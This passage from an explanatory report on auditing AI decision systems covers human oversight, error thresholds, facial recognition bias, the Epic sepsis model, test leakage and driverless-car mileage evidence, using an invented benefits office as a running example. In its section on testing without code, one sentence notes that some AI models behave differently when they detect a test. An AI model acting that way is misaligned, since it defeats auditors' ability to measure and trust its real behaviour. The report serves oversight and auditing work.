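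Those experiments used much weaker systems than today's, and many were laboratory tasks with volunteers, so auditors should not use the averages to predict how a particular office will do. But the reason for the losses still seems relevant. A person adds accuracy only by knowing when to disagree with the system, and as the system improves, disagreeing is right less often.

Later results give little reason to assume the problem has gone away. By the researcher's standard, the video experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points with help, which was still higher than the AI system's 0.55. That standard favours the system because the researcher had read its comments. The experts also scored every video twice, so practice may explain some of their improvement.

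*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for people checking the work of AI agents. The display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An auditor should therefore not accept shorter review times or a survey showing that staff are satisfied as evidence that oversight has improved.

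A combination of person and AI system that is slightly less accurate on average may still be worth having if the person prevents the worst errors. The auditor should count these severe errors separately. If the office says its caseworkers are there to stop catastrophic refusals, it should be able to report how many they have stopped.

### Overriding often without preventing discrimination

Officers using VioGén rarely changed its ratings. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, people often overrode an AI system but did not correct its bias.

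For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

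About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. They often overrode both, choosing the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time even when the system graded that person clearly higher. Without a system, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. Recommendations that people frequently reject can evidently still change the overall pattern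 of their choices.

EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the work for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The size of the effects may not carry over to real hiring, because participants picked applicants in an online task. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, however, people described their role as representing their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override, and said they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

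An auditor can detect the bias only by comparing final outcomes by group, ideally against decisions that people made without the system. An auditor who found the professionals' high override rate in a company's log might have mistaken it for proof of independent judgement.

An overall catch rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 380 of the benefits office's 500 errors affect its 9,000 claims from employees, and 120 affect its 1,000 claims from self-employed people. Caseworkers correct 188 of the errors in employees' claims and 12 of those in self-employed people's claims. The overall catch rate is still 40%, but it is 49% for employees and 10% for the self-employed. Not counting any correct decisions that caseworkers change to wrong ones, about 2% of employees' claims end in an error, compared with almost 11% of self-employed people's.

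## How well must the system perform before release?

Operators catch only some of a system's errors, so a regulator also has to decide how many errors the system may make in the first place. "97% accurate" is not enough to settle that. A performance threshold that an auditor can test has four parts:

- a measure, such as the number of eligible claimants the software refuses
- a comparator, which is the standard that makes the result good or bad
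- a population, meaning the people and conditions for which the result has to hold
- a reason for choosing this level over a higher or lower one

Article 15 of the AI Act, with its "appropriate" level of accuracy, leaves most of this to the provider.

### Better than whom?

Suppose the software in the invented benefits office wrongly refuses 100 of every 10,000 claims. Whether that is good enough depends on the comparator.

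| Comparator | Wrongful refusals per 10,000 claims | Does the software pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The average caseworker working alone | 160 | Yes |
| A competent caseworker with time to read the file | 90 | No |
| The existing process as a whole, with its lost documents and its second check | 120 | Yes |
| A fixed maximum set by the ministry | 50 | No |

The average caseworker is the easiest of these to beat, because the average includes people who are tired, new or careless. A competent caseworker is a higher standard but harder to measure, since no office keeps separate error statistics for its competent staff.

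Comparing the whole process after the software is introduced with the whole existing process shows whether claimants would be better off, and Vought's memorandum requires US agencies to make a comparison of this kind. If the office would drop the second check when it brings in the software, the comparison must include that loss. If the existing process is terrible, however, the new one can do better and still perform badly.

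A fixed maximum avoids that problem. It also works for tasks that nobody does by hand, such as comparing one photograph with millions of others. But it can block a system that would do less harm than the current arrangement. In the table, for example, a ministry that insists on a maximum of 50 leaves claimants with 120.

A regulator can require a system to pass more than one of these comparisons, and probably should if the system could cause people to lose their income or their lives.

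### Why most flagged claimants can be innocent

The choice of measure matters as much as the comparator. Three measures are standard for a system that sorts cases into two groups, and for the office's fraud flag they mean the following:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of fraudulent claims that the software flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of honest claims that it leaves alone.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent.

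Suppose the office runs the flag on 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. The flag has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 900 ÷ 5,850, or about 15%, so about 85% of the people flagged are innocent. The software flags only 5% of honest claimants, but they outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1. A manager who takes "95% specificity" to mean that a flagged person is 95% likely to be guilty badly overestimates the likelihood.

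Overall accuracy is even less useful here. The flag classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly, or just under 95%, while software that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate.

Precision also depends on how common fraud is. If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent,

**precision = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))**

If a provider tested the same flag on a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent, it would measure a precision of about 95%. That figure would be correct for the sample, but the office couldn't use it to predict how the flag would perform on its own claims. An auditor who sees a precision figure should therefore ask how common the condition was in the test data.

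High precision is possible for rare events, but only if specificity is extremely high. For half of the flagged claims to be fraudulent, the office's flag would need a specificity of about 99.1%. London's Metropolitan Police achieved much higher precision with live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct and that the false positive rate was 0.0003%. Neither figure measures sensitivity, the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognised when they walked past.

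### Where should the software draw the line?

Most software of this kind gives each case a score and acts when the score passes a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people. The best threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does.

Let *q* be the probability that a particular claim is fraudulent, *A* the cost of acting against an honest claimant, and *B* the cost of missing a fraud. Flagging the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *A*, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *q* × *B*. Flagging is cheaper when

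***q* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)**

The rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that the software's probabilities are calibrated. The costs below are invented.

| What happens after a flag | Cost if the claimant is honest | Cost of a missed fraud | Flag when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office asks for a payslip | €50 | €4,000 | 1.2% |
| The payment stops for two days | €500 | €4,000 | 11% |
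| The payment stops for ten days and some people fall behind on rent | €6,000 | €4,000 | 60% |

The same score can therefore justify a letter asking for payslips but not a suspension. Suspending the 5,850 claims flagged above for ten days would cost honest claimants about €29.7 million and prevent €3.6 million of fraud. Asking for payslips would cost about €250,000 and prevent the same fraud, if the payslips expose it.

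Engineers can do this arithmetic but have no special authority over its inputs, such as how much public money one family's tenancy is worth, which testing can't measure. The office keeps the money it saves from fraud, while the claimant suffers most of the harm from a wrongful suspension, so an office that sets the threshold on its own will tend to count the savings more fully than the harm. A software company that ships a default threshold also makes this choice, without telling anybody. This is a reason for a minister or legislature to decide openly how bad a missed fraud is relative to a wrongful suspension, so that claimants can challenge the decision. An auditor can at least ask who chose the threshold and what ratio it implies. A threshold of 11%, for example, means that the office treats a missed fraud as eight times as bad as a wrongful suspension.

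### Driverless vehicles and the careful driver

British law on driverless vehicles combines two of the comparators, human drivers and the existing system as a whole. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with the vehicles than without them.

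The UK government published draft safety principles for automated vehicles in June 2026 (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft describes the careful and competent driver as a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or distracted.

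The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had put forward three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed on little except that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics thought it too low for machines that never get tired. The department answers that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that going beyond international rules would delay vehicles that could already be saving lives.

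Some evidence suggests that a demanding standard can be met. The department cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, in which its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. As the department acknowledges, these results come from one company in another country. They suggest that the cars are safer than the average driver, but do not show whether they are safer than a careful one.

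The draft sets no numerical target. It lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. Some respondents wanted a target, such as a given percentage reduction in collisions. The department rejected this because early deployments will be too small to prove such a figure, collision records are unreliable in some areas, and collisions can be counted only after the vehicles are on the road. These are good reasons not to rely on a collision target at authorisation, but weaker reasons to have none afterwards, when the government must report on the vehicles' safety every year anyway.

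Two of the principles are specific enough for an auditor to check. Any human drivers used for comparison should be representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, and should have driven in comparable places, so a developer could not pass by comparing motorway miles with city streets. The vehicles should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so fewer deaths among car passengers would not offset more among cyclists.

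The international rules use nearly the same standard. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first regulation on fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185, requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The Department for Transport expected it to come into force in early 2027.

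Manufacturers must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. They do this mainly through a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. The regulator also examines how the company manages safety and whether its simulations, track tests and road tests are sound. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

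A standard like "careful and competent" needs interpretation before anyone can fail a vehicle for not meeting it. The Dutch vehicle authority has tried to define it for cars that keep themselves in lane by comparing the car's behaviour with that of a driver good enough to be admitted to the training programme for driving examiners. The comparison still requires judgement, but two examiners could at least discuss the same drive.

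### An eye test with numerical goals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often uses numbers to assess diagnostic devices. Its guidance on device trials describes a performance goal as a figure that the agency considers sufficient for judging a result. The goal is specific to the device and its purpose.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It was the first device authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

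The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and his colleagues published the trial the same year. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The researchers had set goals in advance of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity for detecting more than mild disease. They could compare the software's result with a specialist reading centre's grading for 819 patients.

| | Goal | Result |
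|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 173 of 198 (87.4%) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |

The software passed, but the trial included only 198 diseased patients, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be a few points below the goal. Its precision in the trial was as high as 73% because almost a quarter of the patients had the disease. In a clinic where one patient in ten had it, precision would fall to about 48%.

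So many false positives would be intolerable for a flag that stops somebody's income. Here they lead to an eye examination that the patient did not strictly need, so the goals can reasonably allow them. The 25 patients whose disease the software missed are the greater worry, and the advice to come back in a year limits the harm only if they follow it.

The FDA's rule for this type of device requires evidence of sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use, but it does not make these goals, or any other figures, a general minimum. A later manufacturer can usually seek clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so the product is compared with another machine.

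### Police facial recognition and the match threshold

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from a source such as a security camera. The software scores how alike two faces are and returns the candidates that score above a match threshold. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested that software for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. Some searches were for people in the database and others were for people who were not.

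| Match threshold | Searches that found the right person | False matches, everyone | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The false-match columns give the share of searches that returned a match even though the person was not in the database. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds the right person in fewer than one more search per hundred, but produces a false match in about 30 more per hundred. Far more of these false matches affect Black women than white women.

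The strictest setting, 0.90, removes the false matches but not all the differences between groups. Among people who were in the database, the software found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people at this setting. A false match usually puts at risk somebody already in the database, who may become a suspect because a stranger looks like them.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold but reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches producing a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Biometric Update dates both the announcement and the reversal to November 2024 in *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial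 recognition helps*, which covers a police inspectorate review that the Home Secretary commissioned in November 2025.

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, a higher threshold mostly removed incorrect matches. Real searches often use much poorer pictures than the volunteers' photographs, so the police probably lost more correct matches than the test results would suggest. The inspectorate also found that successful matches fell. To settle the dispute, the council needed the number of correct and incorrect matches in real cases at each threshold. The inspectorate found that forces often lacked the information even to judge how effectively they used the technology.

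The dispute was about the harm done by two errors, losing a lead and wrongly putting someone on a list of candidates, although the police argued it in terms of operational effectiveness. Officers notice when they lose a lead, but a person wrongly listed may never find out.

The authorities have not disclosed the current threshold. In its *Summary* (2025) of the test, the Home Office says that at the operational setting the software returns a true match in over 99% of searches where the database contains one. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The national database is also roughly a hundred times as large as the test database, so each search has many more chances of a false match.

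The Home Office relies on a trained operator and an investigating officer to check each candidate, and says nobody acts on the software's result alone. But inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias more than a year after the police did.

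Replacement software has done much better on the same kind of test. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), it made no errors within a certain range of thresholds, but differences between groups appeared outside that range. The government plans to let police use the software in 2027 and to require independent evidence that such systems are not biased, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The requirement will achieve little unless the evidence covers the threshold that officers actually use.

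#### One limit, two verdicts

The College of Policing suggests that live facial recognition should normally raise a false alert for fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who pass the camera and are not on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) applied this limit to software used by Essex Police.

At a threshold of 50 and with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the expected false alert rate was 1 in 1,900 overall but about 1 in 375 for Black women. The software would have met the limit on average but not for Black women, and the laboratory judged it not equitable at that setting. With 1,800 faces on the watchlist, the rate for Black women fell to about 1 in 3,700 and the software passed. A limit on false alerts therefore has to specify the size of the watchlist and whether every group must meet it.

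The laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups at the threshold of 55 that Essex used. This offers limited reassurance because there were only seven false alerts, from three people, and the whole figure for Black women came from one woman.

A field test by Cambridge University then found that, at the same threshold, the software recognised 50.7% of the people it should have, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test on recorded video, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the software was also significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. Essex Police had already paused its use of the system. Its earlier equality assessment had relied on tests of other companies'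 software, although a score of 55 on one product has no fixed relation to a score on another.

### Which errors should be equal across groups?

A requirement of "no bias" doesn't specify which measure must be equal across groups. Suppose the benefits office's fraud flag has the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity (95%) for everyone, but 1% of claims from employees are fraudulent, compared with 3% from self-employed people. Its precision is then 15% for employees and 36% for the self-employed. A flagged employee is much more likely to be innocent than a flagged self-employed person, even though the software flags honest people in both groups at the same rate.

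The office could equalise precision by using a stricter threshold for employees, but then it would catch a smaller share of their fraud. In work published in 2016 and 2017, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Alexandra Chouldechova proved that any imperfect system faces this conflict when the underlying rates differ between groups. It cannot have both equal precision and equal rates of both kinds of error.

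The regulator has to choose which error rate matters most, and should base that choice on the harm each error causes. If a fraud flag stops a payment, the most important figure is the share of honest people in each group who lose their money. For a cancer test, it is more likely to be the share of sick people the test misses. The regulator should also treat recorded fraud rates with some suspicion. If an office has investigated self-employed people more often than others, it will have found more fraud among them for that reason alone.

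### A fixed number or a case for each system?

With a fixed numerical threshold, everyone faces the same test, an outsider can check the result, and a company that has spent millions on a product can't argue its way past a failure. It is also harder to change the threshold after complaints, as the police did.

But a threshold's usefulness depends on what it measures and under what conditions. The same software met the 1 in 1,000 limit with one watchlist and failed it with another. A threshold can also stay in force long after better systems have made it too easy to meet, and developers will work towards whatever the regulator measures.

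Case-by-case justification suits tasks such as driving, where no single figure covers a child behind a parked van, a police officer's hand signal and black ice. A safety case can deal with each hazard in turn. But the company writes it, so a regulator needs expert staff to find what the argument leaves out. The regulator may also judge confident and hesitant applicants inconsistently.

A numerical threshold seems the better main test when the task is narrow, people agree on what counts as an error, and errors are common enough to count, as with the eye test. In the benefits office, the first two conditions hold for applying income rules but less well for judging whether somebody had a good reason to miss an appointment. A regulator could cap the share of eligible people wrongly refused, apply that cap to every sizeable group of claimants, and require a written justification for everything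 the cap doesn't cover.

Driving systems need the fuller argument of a safety case, but that argument can still include numbers. The developer can state in advance which results would invalidate each claim, such as more than a given number of late reactions to pedestrians in a set of track tests. If the developer cannot name any result that would stop the release, the regulator has no threshold to enforce.

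## What testing justifies release, and what should reopen the decision?

Once a regulator has set a threshold, developers usually test the system against it in stages, starting where a failure harms nobody and ending in everyday use. In the invented benefits office, the stages would look like this.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The company tries the software on past claims that it kept out of training | Whether the software handles new claims of the same kind | How it would do in another office or under new benefit rules |
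| Outside data | A different office runs it on its own past claims | Whether it copes with other claimants and other record-keeping | How it handles live claims with documents still missing |
| Simulation | Engineers feed it invented claims, such as two people with the same name and birthday | What it does in rare or dangerous situations | Failures that nobody thought to simulate |
| Running unseen | It scores live claims for three months while caseworkers decide without seeing the scores | Performance on current claims | How caseworkers will react to its advice |
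| Limited pilot | It is used for real decisions in one district | How people and software work together, and how much work they create | Rare failures, and problems that appear only at full scale |
| Full release | Every claim goes through it | Rare failures and slow changes | Anything in time to protect the first people affected |

Developers can safely repeat a lethal situation only in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers had caused all of these crashes, so the test could not reveal the kinds of crash that only a driverless car would have.

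A pilot affects real people, so it needs its own limits. The AI Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before sale, normally for up to six months with one extension of the same length. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended this option, previously limited to systems on the Annex III list, to AI in regulated products. The US memorandum's exemption for pilots has no such time limit.

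### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic Systems' sepsis warning model before anyone outside the company had published a thorough test of it. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, released the first version in 2018. The model gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes.

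Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) but still flagged 18% of all stays. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an alert matters most.

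The two sets of figures differ partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. A model built that way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, but did not think the company had made a mistake in its analysis.

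The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three external studies, covering more than 900,000 cases, and reported an AUC of 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported that in two Texas emergency departments in 2023, the model caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

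#### What has changed since

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

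It still produces many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss far more cases or be overwhelmed by alerts.

In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. An auditor at a hospital that has not installed the new version should not accept its results as evidence about the software in use there.

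Wong and colleagues tested the model while doctors were receiving its alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to identify sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing doctors the alerts, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

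Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested a new version of a sepsis prediction model before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, recorded the model's scores for 198,494 visits without showing them to clinicians. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. At one setting, the model caught 82% of cases under the definition it had been trained on, and staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

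### Why test scores come out too high

Leakage occurs when a system's training data or inputs contain information about the right answers that the system would not have in real use. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's predictions partly reflected the doctor's own conclusion. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported that researchers had found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 scientific fields.

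In the benefits office, leakage might start with how the company divided its data. If a claimant renews every six months and the company splits the claims at random, some of that person's claims will be in the training data and others in the test. The software can then do well on the test by recognising the person. The company can prevent this by keeping all of a claimant's records on the same side of the split. Testing on claims that arrived after training ended also shows how well the software performs on newer cases.

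Using the same test set repeatedly to choose among versions of a system inflates the score. Suppose the company builds 20 versions of its software, all of which are really 95% accurate, and tries each on the same 400 claims. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best will score about 97% by luck. The auditor should ask how many versions the company tried and then have the chosen one tested on claims that nobody has used before. For a language model, the auditor also needs to know whether the test questions were on the internet when the company collected its training text.

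An honest test can still use the wrong sample. The test claims may come from a city office where most people have one employer, while the software will be used in a farming district where people have several. Excluding cases also limits what a test can show. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. There may be a good technical reason for such an exclusion, but the published accuracy doesn't apply to those patients, who still need treatment.

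### Testing a system without its code

The Michigan researchers compared the stored scores from Epic's model with what later happened to the patients, so they didn't need to see how the model worked. An auditor can do the same with any system that keeps its outputs, as long as the auditor, not the provider, decides what counts as a correct answer.

If the auditor can also submit cases, more tests are possible. In the benefits office these might be:

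- Submit recent claims that experienced staff have already decided independently, and compare the answers.
- Change one fact that should not matter, such as the claimant's birthplace, and check that the decision stays the same.
- Change one fact that should matter, such as income just above or below the limit, and check that the decision changes.
- Remove a payslip and see whether the software asks for it, refuses the claim or treats the income as zero.
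- Submit the same claim twice, a week apart, and look for a different answer.

The auditor should use the same service as the caseworkers and record the software version and settings for each test. These tests can show that birthplace changes a decision, but not why, and they will probably miss faults that occur only with an unusual combination of facts. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, which is a particular worry with agents. For systems that can do serious harm, a regulator also has good reason to demand the code, the training records and the developers' own failed tests.

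### Who has to check, and who pays?

Under the AI Act, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems can do their own conformity assessment, the check before sale that a product meets the law's requirements. In some cases, the provider needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved for such checks. *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, an unofficial compliance guide, describes the routes.

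| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, including those for jobs, benefits, policing and border control | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has applied the harmonised standards | The provider, if it chooses |
| Biometric systems without those standards | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |

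The benefits software belongs in the first row, so nobody outside the company has to test it before the office buys it. The company checks its own documents and quality procedures, then signs a declaration that the software complies. If the office wants outside testing, it has to ask for it in the contract.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. Under the Digital Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Most of those standards are still unfinished, so few manufacturers could use the option today.

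Even an outside check has a weakness, because the provider usually pays for it. A testing company that fails too many products may worry about losing customers. The Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for any outside assessment of certain systems, including many built on the provider's own general-purpose model, but the Commission must pass the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly.

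Evidence from pollution control suggests that test results could be biased if AI providers choose and pay their own testers. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so the payment alone may not explain the improvement. A regulator could copy the whole arrangement for AI by collecting fees from providers and choosing the tester itself.

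### How many clean trials are enough?

A test without failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *n* gives

***n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p***

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a pilot of 300 cases without a failure, that limit is about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 trials if none fail, or about 47,000 if one fails.

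A case counts as "clean" only if somebody has checked it. To show that its software made fewer than one catastrophic error per 10,000 claims, the benefits office would have to check 30,000 claims. At 12 minutes each, the checks would take 6,000 hours, or 80 working days for all ten caseworkers.

The trials also have to resemble real use, be independent of one another and involve the same version of the system. A thousand claims from one employer, all with the same payslip layout, might amount to little more than one trial of how the software reads payslips. A company cannot keep repeating the test until the system passes. A system that fails 3 times in 1,000 on average has only a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure, but a company that runs ten such tests has a 40% chance of at least one failure-free result to publish.

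#### The 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Road crashes in the United States were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

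That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating a fatality rate near the human level to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

The number of miles needed also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. At that level, 64 million miles would be enough, but a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would pass half the time.

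#### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, very close to RAND's figure of 275 million. This does not establish that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths in those miles, whoever is at fault, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. RAND's death rate for human drivers also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo drives mostly in cities. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical conclusion about deaths.

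The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of the expected 58. Even if luck kept the count that low, the true reduction is unlikely to be much below 85%. Waymo does the analysis itself, but the crash data come from reports that federal rules require it to file, anyone can download them, and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods.

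The average hides large differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare, and none of the cities has much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. The comparison is with the average driver rather than the attentive one, because nobody knows how many miles attentive people drive.

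For a regulator, the most awkward limit is that the total mileage combines many versions of the software. The newest version may be better than earlier ones, but it has driven only some of those miles. Waymo says it uses a separate safety case to decide whether to release each version, then uses the crash data to check whether such decisions were sound. When California and Arizona first let Waymo's cars carry passengers, the cars had not yet driven the miles that now support the case for them.

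### Release on conditions

If the best evidence arrives only after release, permission to release should depend on collecting and acting on it. A sensible permit would specify the software version, the places and people it covers, the figures the deployer must monitor and the results that would end the permit.

#### Drift

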